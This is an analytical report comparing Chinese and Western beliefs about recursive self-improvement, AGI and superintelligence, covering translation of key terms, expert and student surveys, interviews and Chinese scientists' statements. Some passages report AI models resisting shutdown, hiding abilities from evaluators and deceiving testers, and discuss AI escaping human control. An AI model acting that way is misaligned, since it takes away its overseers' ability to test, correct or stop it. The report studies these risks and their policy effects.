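# Beliefs about recursive self-improvement and superintelligence in China and the West, and their effect on government policy on AI risk

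## What the beliefs are, and how they can be observed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. Many people in Western AI safety circles expect RSI to make AI more capable than humans, perhaps within years, and fear that people will then lose control of it. Analysts disagree about whether Chinese scientists, companies and officials expect the same, and about whether such expectations affect any government's policy on AI risk. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from translation and from treating several separate beliefs as one.

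### The terms and their Chinese equivalents

An intelligence explosion is a runaway form of RSI, in which capability rises far past the human level in a short time. The British mathematician Irving John Good introduced the phrase in a 1965 paper (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

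Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later recast the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about returns on investment, asking how much cognitive ability a system gains when it reinvests the ability it already has. The gain may be far too small for an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds mathematically that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, is harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a point. So a person can think that AI already speeds up AI research and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

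Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks; AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, owes its current meaning largely to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name describes an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field. (The US government's capitalised "Super Intelligence", a label from 2026, refers instead to AI in general.) Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even in English, writers have given "singularity" and related terms overlapping and shifting meanings, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers.

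| English term | Chinese term | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进; also 自我递归提升 | recursive self-improvement; self-recursive raising |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸; more loosely 智能爆发 | intelligence explosion; intelligence outburst or surge |
| AGI | 通用人工智能; sometimes 强人工智能 | general or general-purpose AI; strong AI |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | super intelligence |
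| Loss of control | 失控 | losing control, getting out of control |
| Safety, security | 安全 (*anquan*) | both |

智能爆炸 is easy to translate as "intelligence explosion", since 爆炸 is the word for what a bomb does. 智能爆发 is harder to translate because Chinese writers use 爆发 for volcanoes, epidemics and wars, but also for booming markets and industries. An executive who uses 智能爆发 may mean Good's runaway process, or may mean only that AI is booming. The translation "intelligence explosion" leaves out the second meaning.

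Translation can also suggest a belief that the original text does not express. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official but non-binding document published in September 2025, says that a sudden 跃迁 in AI's level of intelligence cannot be ruled out. China Daily, a state newspaper, translates the word as "leaps", as does *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. A leap implies no particular cause, and the passage does not mention AI improving AI. But when the Greek news site Enikos retold a Reuters story about the framework in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου*, it used the word έκρηξη ("explosion"). A Greek reader could reasonably have concluded that Beijing's regulators had adopted Good's hypothesis.

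A year later, a Chinese document did name recursive self-improvement. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes a self-accelerating trend of 自我递归提升. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. A search for 递归自我改进, the more literal translation of the English term, would miss this passage.

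Analysts disagree about whether 通用人工智能 means the same thing as "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Chinese authors use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They trace the Chinese term to Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI", who coined it for the same concept. This is good evidence of the term's standard meaning, but a given author may still use it differently. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025), an article on the nuclear analogy in AI governance, refers to breakthroughs in 通用人工智能 "represented by" large language models, which implies that the technology already exists. After the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of 通用人工智能 in 2023, an article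 in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, cites that episode as a reason to read the phrase as "general-purpose AI".

The meaning of 通用人工智能 may be changing. Zilan Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, accepts the modest reading for 2017 but not for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, whose drafters mention 通用人工智能 and "general-purpose large models" separately, as if they were different things. A sensible translation therefore depends on the surrounding sentence. "AGI" is fair if the author places the technology in the future and compares it with human ability, but not if the author is describing chatbots already on sale.

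*Anquan* causes more confusion than any other word on the list, because it means both "safety" and "security". An official phrase built on it can refer to preventing accidents, protecting the state or controlling content. Translators pick one English word or the other. TC260 calls its own document a "safety" framework in English, while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* calls it a "security" framework. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues (2021) wrote about opaque models and uncontrollable machine consciousness, which a Western reader would call safety problems, but their paper's English title is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

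Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the language of Chinese media and politics, argues that this ambiguity has led Western analysts to see agreement where there is little. When Chinese AI companies signed an *anquan* pledge in December 2024, some American observers took it as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with the *anquan* standards of March 2025, to which ten of the seventeen signatories contributed. Those standards require developers to test chatbots against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". This is strong evidence that *anquan* covers political content, but it does not show that the term excludes accidents and loss of control. TC260's newest *anquan* framework describes models that resisted shutdown and hid their abilities from evaluators.

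失控 is similarly broad. Li Qiang, a military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua CISS entry on the term, found no established Chinese definition of it for AI. He proposed that it means a system fails to operate as people intend, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. But his entry also covers terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which the framework he draws on classifies as a loss of control over knowledge. Counting how often 失控 occurs in official documents will therefore overstate how much officials worry about AI escaping human direction.

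### Five questions inside one belief

People who follow the US-China AI competition often ask whether Beijing is "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines the word as the belief that AI able to surpass people in essentially all cognitive domains is possible and likely within years, a belief that justifies large investment in building it. The definition joins possibility to timing, and leaves out danger altogether. It is better to ask five questions:

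1. Is AI that far exceeds human ability possible?
2. Is it near, that is, years away and not decades?
3. Will it come through RSI?
4. Is it dangerous?
5. Should governments slow it down?

Someone can hold one of these beliefs without holding the next. Framework 2.0 says that a leap in intelligence is possible and that an AI might then compete with humanity for control, but it gives no date. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, pursues advanced AI as a business, but ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that today's most powerful systems are "far from AGI".

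Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AGI to come through machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results. Qian finds this view widespread among Chinese scientists and contrasts it with the American laboratories' bet on AI that writes the code for its own successor. People can also believe AGI is dangerous without predicting when it will arrive. Liu and colleagues warned in 2021 that humanity may face grave risks once it enters an age of AGI, and urged thorough preparation, but their abstract doesn't say how far off that age is.

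Some people believe that AI is dangerous but not that it should be slowed down. This gap between beliefs matters most for policy, and it also exists outside China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that an AI able to develop its own successor may come soon, and that only hubris or insanity could make anyone think the technology free of risk. He still counts building it among the best ways for humanity to advance. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, went further. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

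### Whose beliefs

Neither China nor the West holds a single set of beliefs, so five groups need separate treatment. The first is the Western AI safety community, made up of researchers and organisations, mostly in the United States and Britain, who treat loss of control over AI as a leading risk. One member is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The second group is Western AI researchers at large, among whom the safety community is a minority. The other three groups are Chinese academics, company staff and officials.

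Mixing these groups produces differences that have little to do with nationality. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by CNA in September 2026, compares an American debate about extinction with the views of Chinese policymakers who regard AI as powerful but governable. Anthropic's researchers and China's regulators do different jobs, so they would probably talk about AI differently even if they lived in the same city. In the same article, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, compares experts with experts and finds that they "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. His comparison is fairer because it matches people in similar roles, though it isn't conclusive, since he has spent years promoting dialogue between such experts.

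The groups also overlap. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Gao Wen, who runs a state-backed laboratory, once briefed Xi Jinping.

Some official bodies in China have more influence over AI policy than others. The Party leadership under Xi sets the general direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into programmes such as AI Plus, the August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and must approve chatbots before their public launch. It also guides TC260, which issues non-binding frameworks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, considers these frameworks a good indication of how technical experts and policy advisers think. The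 Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, and has its own think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models threaten China's critical infrastructure. His warning is about a rival's AI, so it is little evidence of whether he fears AI itself. State-backed laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do research and advise the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies are able to test models and follow through.

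### Stated and held belief

Nearly all the evidence is about stated beliefs, meaning what a person or institution says in public. Their held beliefs, the ones they act on, are much harder to observe.

Chinese scientists and companies speak under political constraint, because the Party has its own aims for AI and they need its approval. This can affect what they say as well as what they leave out. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by creatively interpreting AI Plus, which is ostensibly a programme about applications. A grant proposal about factories and hospitals may therefore come from people who are thinking about human-level AI. A scientist may also repeat the phrase "preventing loss of control" because it appears in an official framework.

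Companies in every country make public statements to appeal to investors and customers. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, described a loop in which AI learns from its own actions in an interview shortly before the company went public. Qian concedes that Zhang had a commercial motive, but points out that academics and state scientists with no shares to sell describe much the same design. In the United States, OpenAI wants Washington's support, which its claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" could help it win.

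Governments use diplomatic statements to bargain. On 14 September 2026, after American AI executives had called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun deplored "fearmongering". The next day, ETV Bharat reports, he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control". The two statements are compatible, but both suited a government that was preparing for talks with Washington and objected to rules made without it, so they are weak evidence of what the ministry expects AI to do.

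Conduct is sometimes better evidence of belief than statements are, but it can also be ambiguous. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian argues that both are attempting RSI by most technical readings, although neither used the term. But automating code is profitable whatever a company believes about superintelligence, so doing it does not establish the belief. Inaction is ambiguous too. Chinese companies had built no clusters of 100,000 AI chips by early 2025, and ChinaTalk sets out two possible explanations. American export controls may have kept the chips away, or no investor may have believed in AGI enough to gather the many chips that China did have. Broken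 promises are equally hard to interpret. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit of 2024, but compliance was also patchy among signatories from other countries.

Actions are the best evidence of a belief when they require a large sacrifice and make sense only if the actor holds that belief. ChinaTalk suggested in advance that one such sign of a belief that AGI is near would be the government or major investors starting to radically centralise resources while changing their public tone.

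Some have concluded from this material that Beijing does not care about AGI and wants AI to drive the existing economy. Others have concluded that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy, whatever its officials say about applications. Qian's phrase, "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", falls between these two views.

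## Surveys and interviews: what researchers and students answer when asked

No recent survey appears to have asked comparable groups of researchers in China and the West the same questions about recursive self-improvement. The evidence comes from international surveys that mostly combine results from all countries, Chinese surveys in which most respondents were not AI researchers, and 25 interviews, one of them with a professor at a Chinese university. In the best direct comparison, which is ten years old, researchers educated in China expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers educated in the United States.

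### The regional gap of 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years, or by 2061. The forecast for a 50% chance was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

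"Region" here means where a person was an undergraduate, which Grace and colleagues used as a stand-in for country of origin. They note that many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. A Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California would have counted as Chinese, so the figure doesn't describe opinion inside Chinese laboratories. The gap remained, however, after they allowed for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question. Differences between workplaces are also unlikely to explain it, since many of the Asian-educated respondents worked alongside Western colleagues.

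It was much smaller for some questions than for others. The table gives the medians that Grace and colleagues reported for the number of years, counted from 2016, until machines could do a job better and more cheaply than people.

| Job | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America | Studied in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
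| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

The job of AI researcher matters most for RSI. The Asian-educated respondents expected that job to be automated only about 12 per cent sooner than the North Americans did, and the Europeans expected it sooner than either. The Asian-educated group also expected machines to take over AI research after they had taken over every occupation, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, so different people probably produced the two figures, but figures that can contradict each other can't support fine comparisons between regions.

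The same survey included questions about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every task within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. Half thought the argument for an explosion was probably wrong, 29 per cent thought it probably right, and the rest put its chances at about even. Grace and colleagues published these answers for all respondents together. The answers show that doubt was common across the field in 2016, so the same doubt among Chinese researchers today would not by itself make them unusual.

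### Later surveys, without the regions

The research group AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey several times. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The most recent round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

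The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the first round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. As in 2016, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 2024 respondents gave 2098.

The abstract of the 2023 study and Portfolio's account of the 2024 one give only worldwide figures, so it isn't clear whether the regional gap remains. The worldwide date is now earlier than 2044, the date implied by the 28 years that Chinese-educated respondents gave in 2016. The gap may have closed, but Chinese-educated respondents may now give an earlier date too, and still differ from the rest of the field. The 2016 figures are therefore not good evidence of Chinese opinion now.

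In the latest round, in December 2024, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Asked what speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the present one, 34 per cent a slower pace, and 29 per cent the current one. So researchers who take catastrophe seriously don't agree on slowing down. Respondents worried about false information more often than about loss of control. Eighty-three per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

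In an online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers about RSI by name, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition allowed for a little human involvement. About 26 per cent of the researchers thought RSI already existed, another 21 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and about 3 per cent said it would never come. Nearly a third considered it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

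Even people who publish on AI disagree about whether self-improving AI already exists. The quarter of experts who say it does and the third who say it's between three and 25 years away probably have different things in mind. Some may count AI that writes most of a laboratory's code, and others only a system that runs the whole research cycle. Almost 40 per cent of the respondents wanted to slow the most advanced systems down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. The poll is weak evidence of what the field thinks, because its 103 respondents chose to answer it online during weeks of alarming headlines. Playtech also gives no breakdown by country.

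### Surveys made in China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the most detailed Chinese survey on human-level AI. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founder of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, ran it with a colleague at the center. They distributed the questionnaire through WeChat, China's main messaging app, between May and July 2021 and collected 1,032 valid responses. About 29 per cent came from AI scholars or developers, and the rest came from people in other sciences, the humanities and a wide range of professions. The survey used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence.

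Most participants believed that strong AI was possible, including over 76 per cent of those in AI research and development. Some 68 per cent said that it would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77 per cent said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent must have held both views.

Zeng and Sun also report separate results for 63 experts who held fellowships or similar honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. They were no more cautious than the others: 72 per cent saw an existential risk and 79 per cent favoured development. Those who were afraid mentioned machines that people could not restrain and would have to compete with for resources. Those in favour hoped for higher productivity, help against natural disasters and exploration of the universe, and a person could easily hold these hopes along with the fears.

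The existential-risk question allowed only a yes or a no. Somebody who sees a 1 per cent chance of disaster could reasonably answer yes, and so could somebody who considers it almost certain. Comparing the 68 per cent with the 10 per cent median from AI Impacts therefore does not show that Chinese respondents worry more.

In the survey, 89 per cent of participants thought strong AI would arrive eventually. The most popular single answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), a later study of Chinese students, misreads this result. It cites the earlier survey as finding that around 90 per cent of participants thought strong AI would appear only after 2120, but the 89 per cent is a running total of everyone who chose any date, from the earliest option up to and including "after 2120".

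Zeng and Sun's own list of key findings is unclear on the point, which adds to the confusion. They also compare the total with a foreign survey's date of 2109 and suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later. But the total is the share of people who named some date, so it can't be compared with a year. Their figures for the honoured experts are better evidence of caution about the near term. Fewer than 5 per cent of these experts, or about three people, thought that autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030. More than a quarter thought that no autonomous AI in the survey's sense, even at the level of a worm or a fruit fly, would exist by then.

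The respondents gave those answers more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Zeng and Sun note that few people in 2021 knew terms such as "strong AI", and they consider this an advantage because the answers reflect people's own thinking. That unfamiliarity is also a reason not to use the answers as evidence of what people think in 2026.

Zeng's centre ran a second poll in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 27.4 per cent of the Chinese respondents supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 per cent supported a pause on all research into large models. If these were alternative answers to one question, as they seem to be, about a third wanted some kind of pause. Nearly 91 per cent agreed that every large model used in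 services to society should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. This was much easier to agree to, because it required nothing of respondents and roughly described what the Chinese government was already building.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

In April 2024 two researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's most prestigious universities. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.49 per cent disagreed. Thirty-five per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI, and 43 per cent opposed it. A year earlier, 58 to 61 per cent of US respondents in YouGov polling had supported a pause, depending on the wording.

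Half of the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Tsinghua's students, who were more familiar with AI, were less likely to agree than Peking's. Only 17 per cent agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64 per cent disagreed. When the researchers asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, AI that pursues the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

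China's future elite may be more worried about AI than the students' answers about extinction suggest. American adults had also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. When the students ranked the risks from AI by how much they concerned them, existential risk received more first-place votes than misinformation or inequality, and only surveillance received more. The students also worried more than Americans about AI in daily life, with 49 per cent reporting little or no worry, compared with 72 per cent of US adults. Their answers depended heavily on whether they were asked about extinction in the abstract, the ranking of AI's dangers or their own lives.

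Eighty-five per cent of the students supported regulation by the Chinese government. This figure is less informative than it looks, because they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and agreeing with government regulation is the safe answer. The Jamestown Foundation article acknowledges this problem and notes that an American poll, whose respondents faced no such pressure, found 82 per cent support for regulation. Sixty-one per cent of the students rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Some of them may have wanted cooperation, which is also Beijing's position, while others may have doubted that anyone would develop AI safely.

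Polls of the general public find a larger national difference. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But respondents could have been thinking about products like translation apps, so their answers don't show what they expect of self-improving AI.

### Interviews on automating AI research

The most detailed study of what researchers think about RSI itself is Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers gave participants a definition of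 an intelligence explosion close to Good's.

Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants said that it would make every other AI risk worse (18 interviews) and that people and institutions would not be able to keep up (17 interviews). Seventeen participants described a similar path in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then carries out research tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself.

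Participants disagreed about the obstacles on that path. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and many of them expected the second to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance. Participants in sixteen interviews expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of RSI.

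Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to reserve research-capable AI for internal use, where outsiders would learn little about it. Participants were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Critics argued that a precise limit misses the real danger and that a vague one can't be enforced. Almost all participants favoured measures to make companies more open, such as compulsory reports on how far they have automated their research.

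Field and colleagues call their sample purposeful rather than random. Seven participants came from a search for publications on subjects such as RSI, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. So people who had already thought hard about the subject were much more likely to take part. The figure of 20 out of 25 shows that concern about RSI exists in leading Western companies and universities, but it does not measure how common that concern is there.

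A short section of the study on other countries reports widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion among Chinese AI researchers, and similar views in Germany and Britain. For China it quotes only Participant 12, a professor at a Chinese university, who said that when the subject comes up on Weibo, a Chinese social network, "people don't think it's possible", and that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. For Europe the only quotation comes from a PhD student in a neighbouring field, who contrasted European attitudes with Silicon Valley's. Field and colleagues rightly call these findings speculative.

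A single well-placed observer can be useful, but Participant 12 was describing reactions on a social network that anybody can join. Participant 12 is also the only participant the study places in China, and is a counterexample to the pattern because they take RSI quite seriously. Elsewhere in the interviews, the professor predicts that humans will become the bottleneck in AI research, that companies will try by all means to remove them, and that researchers will become irrelevant as a result.

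The interviews contain stronger evidence that workplace matters. Participants at the leading American companies said that their colleagues regularly discuss RSI and that their managers encourage it. Academics said that raising it can damage a person's reputation; one said that doing so risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Comparing Chinese professors with staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore partly measure the divide between academia and industry. The study can't show whether China has the same divide, because all five firms it counts as frontier companies are Western.

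### "We are behind, so it is distant"

In a Wall Street Journal report by Stu Woo and Raffaele Huang, carried by Mint (2026) in September 2026, some engineers at China's top AI laboratories described an existential threat as a distant concern. They said that their models trailed American ones by months or more and that the technology was still immature. The report doesn't give the number of engineers, their employers or their exact words, so it shows that some engineers hold this view but not how common it is.

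Being behind the United States is a poor reason to think the danger is far off. A laboratory that is a few months behind should reach the same point a few months later. An American system that escaped human control would be as dangerous to people in Beijing as a Chinese one. Being behind may give a Chinese engineer a reason to feel less responsible, or to think that Americans should slow down first, but neither is a belief about when dangerous AI will arrive.

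Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offered a better explanation in the same report. American researchers may see more dangerous behaviour, she said, because they work with more advanced systems. She added that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. A former employee of a leading company told Field and colleagues something similar to her first point, attributing much of the difference between companies and academia to first-hand experience of how fast the systems had improved. If this explanation is right, Chinese researchers should become more concerned as their own models catch up, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

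But the same interviews suggest other explanations. Some participants said that people who already believe in transformative AI are more likely to join the leading companies, and sceptics pointed out that those companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. If so, working close to advanced models would correlate with belief in RSI without causing it. At least one Chinese laboratory also planned to build self-improving AI itself. According to Mint, Z.ai's co-founder told staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on it.

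The Chinese engineers' view that the technology is immature implies that the danger is distant, and many researchers outside China's laboratories agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, most of them academics. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 per cent that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Yet 77 per cent also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The safety researchers, about 9 per cent of the sample, strongly rejected the idea that AGI is too distant to matter.

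### Problems with the comparison

Optimism about AI is the difference between China and the West that analysts mention most often, but high Chinese optimism in opinion polls is not evidence that Chinese people doubt superintelligence. A person who expects AI to do more good than harm may also expect it to surpass humans soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as a group, gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the same survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Among the Chinese students, 80 per cent expected more good than harm and 50 per cent expected AI to become smarter than people, so at least 30 per cent must have expected both.

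Translation affects the results too. The researchers who ran the student survey could find no natural Chinese equivalent of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, so they used 前沿人工智能 ("frontier AI") instead. Students could take that to mean the newest chatbot. Wording can change even where translation is easy. The survey asks students how worried they are about a threat to the human race, but the article reports their answers as agreement or disagreement and compares them with an American poll about how likely the threat is. A student who considers a catastrophe possible but isn't worried about it could be counted as either agreeing or disagreeing.

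Students at China's two best universities are also a poor comparison for American adults in general, since age and education could account for much of the gap. Nor are students good substitutes for experts, which may matter here. Tsinghua's students were less likely than Peking's to believe that AI would surpass humans, and in Zeng and Sun's survey people in AI and the natural sciences were more likely than others to say that strong AI would never come. A sample with fewer technical people may therefore overstate how convinced China's researchers are about superintelligence.

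Self-selection is a problem in all of these surveys, though it may bias them in different directions. Only 10 per cent of those invited answered the latest AI Impacts survey. The companies most likely to achieve RSI were probably underrepresented, because their researchers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. Zeng and Sun shared their questionnaire through friend groups and WeChat feeds, so nobody can know who saw it and ignored it. People who follow a centre for long-term AI are presumably more interested in strong AI than most. Paying students probably made their survey less dependent on such enthusiasts, but it also removed the anonymity that might have encouraged frank answers.

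A survey that avoided these problems would ask company researchers and academics in both countries the same questions, in Chinese and English versions that translators had checked against each other. It would record where people work now as well as where they studied. It would describe RSI instead of relying on the term, and would ask separate questions about possibility, timing, danger and policy. AI Impacts has published the full set of anonymised responses from 2023. If these include the respondents' regions, an analyst could check, without a new survey, whether the 2016 gap still exists.

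## What Chinese scientists say and sign

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have publicly warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and at least two have signed a call to prohibit its development for now. Many of them also doubt that large language models alone can reach human-level intelligence. They agree with the Western AI safety community more about the danger than about how superintelligence would be reached, since they seldom describe AI that writes the code for its own successor.

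### Why some of them expect catastrophe

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who ran the 2021 survey on strong AI, has made the fullest case for alarm. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gives excerpts from his interview with a *People's Daily* commentator. Zeng calls AGI a tool but thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness, and that people often wouldn't understand what it was thinking or doing. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Developers now shape a model's behaviour partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and Zeng expects this method to fail on a superintelligence. He hopes such a system could develop its own empathy and moral intuition rather than merely follow rules that people impose. Meanwhile, he says, it is better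 to slow down and lay a foundation for safety.

Zeng also has a less technical reason. A superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and he asks why it should treat humans kindly when humans don't treat other forms of life kindly. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and that doing so might take decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American advocacy group, quotes this statement in its compilation *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng is less specific about RSI. His slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* list as a long-term risk that a self-evolving AI might learn to exploit human limitations, but an AI could do that without any explosion in its abilities.

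Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has focused on deception. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and he asked for attention to "existential risks". Most safety measures rely on testing, and the results are worthless if a model can fool its testers. Yao's warning applies to the kind of AI that American laboratories are building. He thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world but expects large models to remain the foundation, according to Qian.

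Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, has compared AI with nuclear technology. He said that if humanity had had a choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) rightly quotes this as an acknowledgement of extreme risk. But Zhang's "if" also implies that humanity did not have the choice, so the remark alone is not an argument for stopping AI development.

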